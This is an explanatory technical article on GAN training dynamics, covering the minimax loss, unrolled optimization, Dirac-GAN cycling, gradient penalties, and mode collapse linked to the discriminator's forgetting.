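# Generator–discriminator training and unrolled optimization: how one learner can exploit another's update rule

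## What does it mean for one network's outputs to be another's training data?

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks with opposed training goals. The generator turns random noise into samples, usually images. The discriminator takes an image and estimates the probability that it came from real data rather than from the generator. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two sources apart, and adjusts the generator to produce samples that the discriminator gives a high probability of being real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, comparing the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

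Diffusion models, which make images by refining noise over many steps, have often scaled better than GANs, as *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) acknowledges. But a GAN turns noise into a complete image in a single pass and, as Chen (2026) points out in *How Generative Models Generate*, doesn't need the discriminator after training. Adversarial training is still used because of this speed. *ROAD* (2026) describes a method that converts the diffusion model SDXL into a one-step generator using only a GAN loss. The method beat every baseline in the comparison on FID, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones.

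A GAN differs from most machine learning in where the discriminator's training data come from. An ordinary image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, whereas half of a discriminator's examples come from the generator and change whenever the generator changes. *On Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes the result as a sequence of tasks. At each iteration, the discriminator has to separate the real data from the generator's current outputs, without access to earlier ones. The generator also faces a sequence of changing discriminators.

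### The loss and the best possible discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the training goal of both networks as one formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G), \qquad V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a real example, drawn from the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$. The noise $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a simple fixed distribution $p_z$, such as a Gaussian, and $G(z)$ is the sample the generator makes from $z$. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random draws. The left-hand average is high when real examples score near 1, and the right-hand average is high when generated samples score near 0. Training the discriminator raises $V$, while training the generator lowers it. The generator can affect only the right-hand average, because the left-hand one does not contain $G$.

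Suppose the generator stays fixed, and call the distribution of its samples $p_G$. At any given point $x$, the discriminator's score contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_G(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best score:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

The optimal discriminator's score is 3/4 where real examples are three times as common as generated ones, and 1/2 where the two are equally common. Its scores therefore show where the generator produces too little and where it produces too much.

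Putting $D^*$ back into the loss shows what the generator minimises against it:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_G)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. The generator's loss therefore ranges from 0, when its samples never overlap with the data, down to $-\log 4 \approx -1.386$, when it reproduces the data distribution exactly and the discriminator's best output is 1/2 everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $p_G$ converges to $p_{\text{data}}$ if the discriminator reaches its optimum every time and $p_G$ improves in small enough steps. They acknowledged that the guarantee no longer holds in real training, which adjusts a network's parameters, because the proof adjusts $p_G$ directly.

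In an example calculated for this reference, the data contain equal numbers of two kinds of image, A and B, and the generator produces A 40% of the time. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and B a score of 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. A scores higher because the generator underproduces it. The loss $V$ is −1.376, a little above its minimum.

### One round of training

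Each network's behaviour depends on its parameters, $\theta_D$ for the discriminator and $\theta_G$ for the generator. The gradient of a loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way along or against the gradient, and a number called the learning rate sets how far. One round of the 2014 algorithm goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of noise vectors, run them through the generator, and draw an equally large batch of real examples.
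2. Score both batches with the discriminator, estimate $V$ from the scores, and take a gradient step on $\theta_D$ that raises $V$. The generator's parameters stay constant.
3. Repeat the first two steps $k$ times in all. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, the cheapest option.
4. Draw fresh noise, generate new samples, and score them with the updated discriminator. Take a gradient step on $\theta_G$ that lowers the average of $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Now the discriminator's parameters stay constant.

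In the last step, the gradient reaches the generator through the discriminator. It combines how the score would change with each pixel and how each pixel would change with $\theta_G$. This calculation doesn't use real images. Goodfellow (2017) wrote in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the generator learns everything it knows about the data through what the discriminator has learned. He compared this to a strange form of reinforcement learning in which the reward function keeps changing, because the discriminator learns as the generator changes.

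This procedure uses alternating updates. With $k = 1$ and learning rate $\eta$, it reads:

$$\theta_D' = \theta_D + \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_D} V(\theta_D, \theta_G), \qquad \theta_G' = \theta_G - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_G} V(\theta_D', \theta_G)$$

Simultaneous updates differ only in that the generator's gradient uses the old $\theta_D$ instead of $\theta_D'$, so both networks move from the same starting point. The 2014 experiments alternated updates, while Goodfellow's tutorial recommended simultaneous steps, one for each network. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a more general version in which the players have different learning rates and may take several steps per turn.

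### Two losses make a game

Ordinary training minimizes a single loss. A GAN has two losses that each depend on both networks' parameters, but each network's update can change only its own parameters, so it is natural to describe GAN training as a game.

The formula above makes the game zero-sum. The generator's loss is $V$ and the discriminator's loss is $-V$, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Common-payoff games are the opposite extreme, because the two players share a single loss. A general-sum game doesn't require the losses to be related in either way, and both players can gain or both can lose.

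The usual notion of a solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair $(D^*, G^*)$ at which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In the zero-sum GAN this means that, for every alternative $D$ and $G$,

$$V(D, G^*) \le V(D^*, G^*) \le V(D^*, G)$$

A perfect generator and a discriminator that answers 1/2 everywhere are in equilibrium. Most generators cannot be perfect, and then an equilibrium may not exist. In *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved this for a simple case where the data follow a Gaussian distribution wider than the noise and the generator is a linear map that cannot stretch the noise. The definition of equilibrium also considers a change by one player while the other stays fixed, so it covers whether the generator could do better against the current discriminator but not how the discriminator would respond.

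In practice most GANs are not zero-sum. Early in training the samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with scores near 0, which is where $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat. The generator then gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a replacement, now known as the non-saturating loss:

$$L_G = -\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log D(G(z))]$$

Both versions push every sample's score upwards, but with different weights. Discriminators usually compute a raw number first, then squash it into a score $D$ between 0 and 1. The loss's slope with respect to the raw number has size $D$ under the original loss and $1 - D$ under the replacement. For a sample that scores 0.01, the replacement's slope is 99 times as steep (calculated for this reference).

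The generator's loss is no longer the negative of the discriminator's, so the game is now general-sum. Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* that the original paper's code already used the non-saturating loss and that later GANs made it their default. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses it to train its one-step generators.

This matters because the Jensen–Shannon result describes a game that few people train. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) offers a partial substitute by proving that the non-saturating version approximately minimises another measure of distance between distributions. Fedus and colleagues doubted that each training step reduces any such measure. They placed the data and the initial samples on two parallel lines, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient, and the non-saturating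 GAN still learned the data.

### Two routes from an update to a later loss

A gradient step on the generator changes its loss by two routes. By the direct route, the current discriminator gives the new samples different scores. By the learning route, the new samples enter the discriminator's next training batch and alter its next gradient step, so one round later it scores the generator with different parameters than it would otherwise have had. The update rule for $\theta_D'$ above shows this second route, since $\theta_G$ on the right-hand side makes the discriminator's next parameters a function of the generator's current ones.

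In the example with two kinds of image, the generator starts at 40% A, and the discriminator is optimal for that mix. The table gives $V$, the generator's loss in the zero-sum game, for three possible shares of A. One column keeps the discriminator fixed, and the other retrains it until it is optimal for the new mix (again calculated for this reference).

| Share of A | Loss with the old discriminator | Loss after the discriminator relearns |
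|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | −1.376 | −1.376 |
| 50% | −1.397 | −1.386 |
| 60% | −1.417 | −1.376 |

By the direct route, more A is always better, because the old discriminator gives A higher scores and those scores don't show when the generator has made enough. Once the discriminator has relearned, the generator loses half of its gain from moving to 50% and all of its gain from moving to 60%. This example favours the direct route because the starting discriminator is already optimal, so the two columns agree for very small changes and separate only as the change grows. Few real discriminators are fully trained between generator steps, and with a partly trained one the two routes can give different results even for a tiny change.

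In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), Metz, Poole and colleagues wrote the generator's full gradient as a sum of two terms, one for the generator's direct effect on the scores and one for its effect through the discriminator's response. They observed that standard GAN training keeps only the direct term. Goodfellow makes the same point about $\min_G \max_D V$ in his tutorial, writing that "we essentially ignore the max operation" when computing the generator's gradient. A learner that follows its own gradient and treats the other learner as fixed is called a naive learner.

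Extra discriminator steps between generator steps bring the discriminator up to date, but the generator's gradient still treats the result as a constant, so it ignores how the discriminator will learn from the new samples. The discriminator learns from them anyway, and as it does, it loses old knowledge. According to *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018), it eventually fails to recognise the kinds of sample that earlier versions of the generator produced.

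Farnia and Ozdaglar switched the learning route off in an experiment. They trained three standard kinds of GAN on two image datasets, handwritten digits and celebrity faces, for 200,000 generator steps each. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more steps. In all six cases the generator's loss fell rapidly while its images lost all their quality. Freezing the discriminator for that long is extreme, but the result shows that a falling loss along the direct route is not evidence of better samples. The discriminator has to keep relearning to hold the generator near the data. The 2014 paper had already warned that if the generator were trained for long without updating the discriminator, it would turn many different noise vectors into the same output, an extreme form of what is now called mode collapse.

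Metz and colleagues proposed restoring the missing term by simulating several future discriminator updates and evaluating the generator's loss after them. The generator's gradient then includes the generator's effect on what the discriminator learns, as well as its direct effect on the loss.

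## Why do the generator and discriminator cycle instead of settling?

The discriminator's relearning keeps the generator near the data, but it can also prevent both networks from ever settling. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with only two parameters. It is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

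Every real example is the number 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the raw score $\psi x$, where the slope $\psi$ is its only parameter. A positive score means that $x$ looks real. (The 2018 paper uses the opposite sign, which reverses the direction of the cycle and changes nothing else.) The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

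### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the generator starts at 1 and the discriminator starts flat. The generated points lie to the right of the data, so the discriminator learns to give lower scores towards the right, and its slope turns negative. The generator moves towards higher scores, so it moves left, towards the data. While it is still to the right of the data, every discriminator update makes the slope steeper. The slope is therefore steepest when the generator reaches the data at 0, and it pushes the generator past it.

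Now the generated points lie on the left, where a negative slope gives them high scores. The discriminator starts to flatten, but it keeps pushing the generator left until its slope is back at zero. By then the generator has reached −1, as far from the data as it began. The second half of the cycle mirrors the first and ends with the generator at 1 and a flat discriminator.

Even if the generator starts exactly on the data, it moves away at once unless the discriminator's slope is already zero. The loss doesn't push the slope towards zero at that point, because real and generated examples are both at 0 and score 0 whatever the slope is.

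### Why the distance never shrinks

The zero-sum loss for this pair is

$$V(\theta,\psi) = f(0) + f(-\psi\theta), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The first term comes from the real data and is constant. Replacing $f$ with $f(t) = t$ gives the bilinear game $V = -\psi\theta$, which has the same cycle and simpler arithmetic. With infinitely small gradient steps, the two parameters follow

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = c\,\psi, \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = -c\,\theta$$

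where $c = f'(-\psi\theta)$ is always positive. It equals 1 in the bilinear game and 1/2 at the equilibrium of the original GAN loss.

The usual test of whether small displacements die out uses the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each rate of change. At the equilibrium it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & c \\ -c & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are $\pm ci$. The real part of an eigenvalue is a rate of growth, or of decay if it is negative, and the imaginary part is a speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so near the equilibrium the pair rotates without any first-order pull inwards or outwards.

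A zero real part is a borderline case that still allows very slow convergence. Mescheder and colleagues ruled this out by differentiating the squared distance from the equilibrium:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta^2 + \psi^2) = 2c\,\theta\psi - 2c\,\psi\theta = 0$$

The discriminator's movement cancels any change the generator's movement makes to their squared distance from the equilibrium, so the pair circles the equilibrium at a constant distance wherever it starts.

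The non-saturating loss changes this only slightly. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium stay the same, but the continuous path now spirals inwards, and its distance from the equilibrium falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. Shrinking that distance from 1 to 0.1 takes roughly 60 turns, and shrinking it from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long (calculated for this reference from the 2018 paper's near-equilibrium formula). Simultaneous steps of any fixed size still fail to converge locally.

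### What finite steps do

Real training takes finite steps, which can carry the generator and discriminator away from the equilibrium even when the continuous path would not. With simultaneous updates in the bilinear game, each step runs along a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it, multiplying the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1 + \eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.1$, one turn takes about 63 steps and leaves the pair 37% farther out than it started. Halving the learning rate reduces the growth to 17% a turn (all calculated for this reference). Rosca and colleagues call such departures from the continuous path discretization drift.

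The parameters stay bounded when the players update alternately. In the bilinear game, if the discriminator moves first, each round leaves $\theta^2 + \psi^2 - \eta\theta\psi$ unchanged, so the parameters move around a nearly circular ellipse. At $\eta = 0.1$, their squared distance from the equilibrium varies by about 10% within a cycle, with no trend from one cycle to the next. Mescheder and colleagues saw the same stable cycles in their simulations.

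Extra discriminator steps between generator steps don't help either. They make the pair rotate faster, and at $\eta = 0.1$, taking more than 400 per generator step makes the bilinear game diverge. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator can never be fully trained while $\theta$ is not zero, because a steeper slope always separates real and generated examples better.

Most GANs use the optimizer Adam, which averages past gradients and rescales each parameter's step. *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* (Feng, Ou and Wang, 2026) proves that Adam diverges on bilinear games, whatever its settings, when both players update simultaneously. For games where Adam can converge, the paper derives the exact range of step sizes that achieves convergence near an equilibrium. Lower momentum (less weight on past gradients) widens that range when the interaction between the players dominates, but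 narrows it in ordinary minimization. In the paper's experiments, GANs with two architectures, trained on two image datasets, also had smaller gradients and better image scores at low momentum.

Momentum can even be negative, so that each step undoes part of the previous one. According to *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games* (Feng, Fujii and colleagues, 2025), negative momentum makes alternating updates converge in bilinear games if the steps are small enough. Simultaneous updates diverge with any momentum.

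### When GAN training does settle

A year before the Dirac-GAN, Nagarajan and Kolter (2017) proved in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* that, under four conditions, simultaneous gradient training converges exponentially fast if it starts close enough to a good equilibrium and takes small enough steps.

1. At the equilibrium, the generator matches the data and the discriminator's raw score is zero on all of it.
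2. The function $f$ curves downwards at zero ($f''(0) < 0$) and has a non-zero slope there.
3. Moving either network away from the equilibrium has a measurable effect, except in directions that lead to another, equivalent equilibrium.
4. All generators close to the equilibrium produce samples in exactly the same region as the data. The technical name for this region is the support of the distribution.

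The proof rests on the Jacobian at the equilibrium, which for general networks has the form

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2f''(0)\,K_{DD} & f'(0)\,K_{DG} \\ -f'(0)\,K_{DG}^{\top} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal blocks describe how each network affects the other's updates, as in the Dirac-GAN. The generator's own block is zero, because a discriminator with the same score everywhere gives every generator the same loss. The discriminator's own block damps its movement, like friction. $K_{DD}$ measures how strongly the scores of real examples respond to the discriminator's parameters. When real and generated samples occur in the same places, a score far from zero in either direction is wrong about half the time, so the loss pulls scores back towards zero. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that damping the discriminator is enough to damp the whole system, because the coupling between the networks carries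 the effect to the generator.

The Dirac-GAN breaks the fourth condition. The data's support is the point 0, and the slightest change to the generator moves its support to a different point. The friction also disappears, because $K_{DD}$ is the average of $x^2$ over the data, and every real $x$ is 0.

Images probably violate the same condition. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images seem to occupy a thin, curved surface in the space of pixel values. A slightly wrong generator produces images just off this surface. Real examples constrain the discriminator's scores on the surface but not how steeply those scores change moving off it, so this steepness is as unconstrained as $\psi$ in the Dirac-GAN.

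Adding a little noise barely damps the cycling. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 blurs both the data and the output of the Dirac-GAN, their supports coincide and the theorem applies. But the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by only 3% with each turn around it, and simultaneous training with the original loss converges only for learning rates below 0.02 (calculated for this reference from the eigenvalues in the 2018 paper).

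This argument doesn't prove that every image GAN trained without a penalty must cycle. Mescheder and colleagues identified two kinds of stable equilibrium that such GANs could reach, but left open when these exist for high-dimensional data.

### Penalizing the discriminator's slope

If the data provide no friction, the training loss can add some. Mescheder and colleagues proposed penalizing the discriminator for steep scores around real examples:

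$$R_1(\psi) = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_x D_\psi(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $\nabla_x D_\psi(x)$ is the gradient of the raw score with respect to the image rather than the parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A similar penalty, $R_2$, uses generated samples instead of real ones. Both are zero-centred, meaning they are smallest when the gradient is zero, as it must be at the equilibrium.

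In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$. The discriminator's equation becomes $d\psi/dt = -c\theta - \gamma\psi$, and the eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2}$$

The real part is negative for any positive $\gamma$, so the circle turns into an inward spiral. In the bilinear game with $\eta = 0.1$, a penalty of $\gamma = 0.1$ exactly offsets the 1% growth of simultaneous updates, and $\gamma = 1$ reduces the squared distance by an average of 9% a step (calculated for this reference). At $\gamma = 2f'(0)$ the rotation stops. Much stronger penalties slow the approach, because a nearly flat discriminator barely moves the generator.

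Mescheder and colleagues proved that general GANs converge locally with either penalty, without the equal-support condition, if the generator can reproduce the data exactly. Their GANs trained stably with $R_1$ on images from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, but quickly suffered mode collapse without a penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter instead penalize the generator when the discriminator's gradient is large.

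The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) lacks this friction. It uses $f(t) = t$, so $f''(0) = 0$ and the second of Nagarajan and Kolter's conditions fails. It also limits the discriminator's slope, for example to between −1 and 1. In the Dirac-GAN, the best slope under this limit is −1 when the generator is to the right of the data and 1 when it is to the left, so the best slope jumps as the generator crosses the data. A discriminator that retrained fully after every generator update could follow the jump, but one that takes a fixed number of steps per update lags behind.

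Mescheder and colleagues proved by contradiction that such training does not generally converge. If the pair converged, the slope would eventually stay within the limit, where the limit has no effect. The updates would then be those of the plain bilinear game, which don't approach the equilibrium. Cycling is also not limited to the case of a single data point. Nagarajan and Kolter found that a WGAN can cycle endlessly with data spread evenly between −1 and 1, where the original GAN converged.

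WGAN-GP replaces the hard limit with a gradient penalty centred on 1 rather than 0. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is $\gamma(|\psi| - 1)^2/2$, which pushes the slope away from zero, the value it must settle at. The push doesn't weaken as the slope nears zero, so with a fixed learning rate the discriminator's steps don't shrink either. Yet WGAN-GP has trained successful image models, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged but did not explain. A method that fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN has no general guarantee of convergence, but it may still work on images.

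### How far the guarantees reach

A local guarantee covers only training that starts near the equilibrium, and new networks start far from it. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which training with $R_1$ alone diverged early, and adding $R_2$ stabilized it.

Training can cycle even under stronger assumptions about the loss. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) studies games that satisfy a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for each player. Under this condition, with the other player fixed, a player's gradient can be small only if its loss is close to the best possible. With a single loss, the condition guarantees that gradient descent reaches a minimum. Mourrat constructed a smooth two-parameter game that satisfies the condition for both players and has one equilibrium.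 Continuous-time training converges to the equilibrium from nearby starting points but circles forever from some that are farther away.

*Stabilizing GANs' Training with Brownian Motion Controller* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the Dirac-GAN converges exponentially from any starting point if training includes added random noise that grows with the distance from the equilibrium. The proof doesn't extend to ordinary GANs, but the method also improved image quality in experiments.

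Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, damped the generator's updates by penalizing the difference between its output and that of a moving average of its past versions. They proved that any positive penalty makes the Dirac-GAN converge locally in continuous time. The method improved the FID of a full-size GAN trained on faces from 3.90 to 3.15, but slightly worsened that of a transformer-based GAN, from 2.17 to 2.27.

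Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, instead damped the speed at which both networks' parameters change, and the Dirac-GAN spiralled inwards in their experiment. They prove only that this speed falls to zero exponentially. In the equations they analyze, the parameters can come to rest anywhere, not just at the equilibrium.

### Reacting to a partner that has already moved

In the Dirac-GAN, each learner responds correctly to the other's current state. The generator always moves towards higher scores, and the discriminator always tilts to separate the current output from the data. But the discriminator's slope also depends on the generator's past positions. In the bilinear game, if the discriminator starts flat, its slope equals minus the sum of the generator's earlier positions, each weighted by the learning rate. When a generator that started on the right reaches the data,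 the slope still reflects all the steps it spent on the right.

Predicting the partner's next step is enough to stop this cycling. Mourrat points out that the extragradient method finds the equilibrium of a bilinear game, while plain gradient steps circle it. Both players take a trial step, then return to where they were and take the real step using the gradients from the trial point. At a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance to the equilibrium shrinks by 0.99% per step, whereas simultaneous updates made it grow by 1% (calculated for this reference). Each player's gradient in this game depends only on the other's parameter, so all of the improvement comes from anticipating the other's move. The generator still treats the predicted discriminator as fixed.

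## Why does the generator collapse onto a few kinds of output?

The Dirac-GAN's generator makes only one output at a time, so its outputs can't become less varied. Most real data contain many modes, or distinct kinds of example, such as the ten digits in a set of handwritten numbers. A generator trained on such data can end up producing only a few of these modes, even if each sample looks convincing.

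### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Metz and colleagues traced mode collapse to the way an ordinary generator update treats the discriminator as fixed. Against a fixed discriminator, each possible sample $x$ has its own loss $\ell(x)$, which falls as its score rises. The generator's loss is the average over its samples, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_G}[\ell(x)] \;\ge\; \min_x \ell(x)$$

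Against a fixed discriminator, a generator's average score equals the highest available score only if every sample has that score. If one point scores higher than all others, the best generator maps all of its noise to that point. Metz and colleagues concluded that each ordinary generator update is a partial collapse towards it. Even a discriminator that answers 1/2 everywhere doesn't reward variety, since it gives every generator the same loss.

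The argument describes where the generator would end up if the discriminator never changed. A single gradient step moves each sample uphill on the discriminator's score, so samples near different peaks can climb different peaks. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, found that in GANs that trained well, real examples sat on wide peaks in the score, which drew nearby samples in different directions. In a collapsed GAN, the score rose in the same direction at almost every generated sample, so the samples moved together and couldn't spread out.

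### A discriminator that lags by one round

Once the samples have gathered at one point, the discriminator learns to give that point a low score, and the generator moves its samples elsewhere. The table, calculated for this reference, shows this process for data that are half A and half B. The generator starts with 60% A. In each round, the discriminator scores A and B optimally for the generator's previous mix, and the generator then moves all of its output to the higher-scoring mode.

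| Round | Generator's share of A before the move | Score of A | Score of B | Share of A after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 100% |

A slight excess of A turns into total collapse within one round, and from then on the generator alternates between making only A and only B. Across the four rounds, it makes equal amounts of each.

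The result depends on how far the generator moves before the discriminator adapts. If the generator could shift only 5 percentage points a round, it would go from 60% to 55% to 50% and stop there. But a real generator can change these percentages only by moving samples through the space of images, and if the samples all move in the same direction, the whole output can shift from one mode to another.

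Metz and colleagues observed this rotation when they trained a standard GAN on data from eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a circle. The generator moved from cluster to cluster and never placed much of its output on more than one at a time. A GAN that drew handwritten digits one column at a time also collapsed and cycled through a series of digit-like blobs.

When the generator rotates among modes, the missing ones come back later, so samples pooled from different stages of training would cover much of the data. The generator can also drop some modes permanently, even if training looks stable, so a method that stops the rotation could still leave modes missing.

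### Counting modes on Stacked MNIST

Measuring how many modes a generator covers requires data with known modes. Metz and colleagues used Stacked MNIST, in which each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. This gives 1,000 equally common combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from the trained generator, identified the digit in each channel with a separately trained classifier, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once.

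The count can hide an uneven spread, because even a combination generated at a tenth of the correct rate has a 92% chance of being counted (calculated for this reference). Researchers therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the generated combinations and an even spread, which is 0 if the spread is even and 6.9 if only one combination ever appears. In one of Metz and colleagues' set-ups, a standard GAN covered about 31 combinations with a KL divergence of 5.99, the same divergence as an even spread over two or three combinations (also calculated for this reference).

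Counts of the combinations a generator covers are hard to compare across papers because they depend heavily on the networks used. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks because reasonably sized GANs covered all 1,000 combinations without any special method. DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, covered 99 combinations in one published comparison and about 850 in another.

### Does the generator profit from the discriminator's forgetting?

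The discriminator loses old knowledge as it trains on new data, a common problem in neural networks called catastrophic forgetting. This can let the generator return to samples that the discriminator once rejected.

On the eight clusters, Thanh-Tung and Tran found that the discriminator at iteration 3,500 classified the generated samples from iteration 3,000 as real. They also tracked the discriminator's scores for a fixed set of generated digits from iteration 10,000 to 200,000. The scores varied seemingly at random, but stayed below 0.5 with a zero-centred gradient penalty.

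*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* tests the discriminator's forgetting outside the adversarial game. In the experiment, a fresh discriminator trained on several sets of 70,000 generated digits, one set after another, with each set saved at a different point in a GAN's training. After it had learned each new set, it recognised far fewer of the previous set's images as fake. The experiment exaggerates the forgetting that happens in a GAN, where the discriminator doesn't train to convergence on each version of the generator.

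The discriminator can appear to forget old samples when it is scoring them correctly. In the table above, A should score 1 once the generator has left it, because every remaining example of A is real. A high score for an old sample is a mistake only if the sample doesn't resemble the data. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator makes this mistake with the generator's old positions on the other side of the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran replaced it with a small neural network that could learn a peak at the real data, and added one old generated point to its training set. The generator and discriminator then almost settled, with only small fluctuations.

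Protecting the discriminator's memory also helps larger GANs. The continual-learning paper penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for recognising earlier samples. On the eight clusters, this raised the average Inception Score, a rough measure of quality and variety, from 2.8 to 7.7. Real data score about 7.9. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty improved DCGAN's FID from 41.4 to 34.8. In a version that already limited the discriminator's slope, FID improved only from 27.2 to 25.5. The paper notes that the penalty can also be seen as slowing the discriminator down, so better memory may not explain the whole gain.

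Mangalam and Garg, in *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, tracked forgetting and collapse together on Stacked MNIST. At each stage they tested whether a small classifier could identify a real image's digits from the discriminator's internal features. As the generator lost modes, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to what it achieved with an untrained discriminator's features. They then added discriminators during training, so that each could specialise in some of the modes, and coverage rose from about 850 digit combinations to all 1,000. Extra discriminators add capacity as well as memory, so the gain may not come from better memory alone. Thanh-Tung and Tran had found that their remedy, which includes giving real examples more weight, clearly improved results on CIFAR-10, but Mangalam and Garg report that it did worse there than a plain DCGAN.

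The generator does benefit from the discriminator's forgetting, but collapse also causes forgetting. When all the generated samples are in one place, the discriminator can reject them without learning anything about distant real examples. Collapse can also occur without forgetting. In one of Thanh-Tung and Tran's experiments, a discriminator with a weak gradient penalty kept a peak at every real example, but the peaks were so narrow that samples between them received almost no gradient. The generator's output still lost some variety.

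### Discriminators too small to notice

A discriminator with perfect memory could still be too simple to detect missing modes. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proves that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full data distribution from a set of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that counts. A generator could therefore come close to the best possible loss while producing only a limited set of images.

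Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox to test trained GANs for this collapse in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* If a generator can make $N$ equally likely images, a batch of about $\sqrt{N}$ will probably contain a duplicate. They used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, then checked those pairs by eye. For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, batches of 400 contained near-duplicates at least half the time, which suggests about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000 photographs in the training set. The duplicates didn't closely match any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorised the data.

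Arora and Zhang then varied only the discriminator's size. The estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to it before levelling off. They called this a crude first test, but Metz and colleagues' results on Stacked MNIST agree with it. Their standard GAN covered about 31 combinations when the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, and 628 when it was half.

Collapse depends partly on capacity and partly on what the discriminator can detect. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that discriminators designed for a particular family of generators can in principle reduce collapse. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still warns that a small measured distance may mean either that the generator is good or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference.

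### A loss that traps samples

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, showed that the standard loss can cause collapse even with an unlimited discriminator that relearns fully after every move. In their simplest case, the data are two points and the generator makes two points. The table compares the standard loss with a "pairing" loss that scores each generated sample relative to a real one. (The standard figures are half of $V$.)

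| Generated points | Standard loss | Pairing loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.477 | −0.347 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.347 | −0.347 |
| One on each real point | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Suppose both generated points are on the same real point. To reach the other real point, one of them has to cross the space between, where the discriminator can classify it as fake. With the standard loss, crossing raises the generator's loss from −0.477 to −0.347, so gradient descent leaves both points where they are. With the pairing loss, crossing does not raise the generator's loss. For $n$ distinct real points, Sun and colleagues proved that the standard loss has $n^n - n!$ arrangements where the generator gets stuck like this, and the pairing loss has none.

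Even a generator that predicted the discriminator's response perfectly would face this barrier. The barrier doesn't arise when the generator can change the proportions of A and B directly, as in the earlier examples, because then no sample has to cross the gap.

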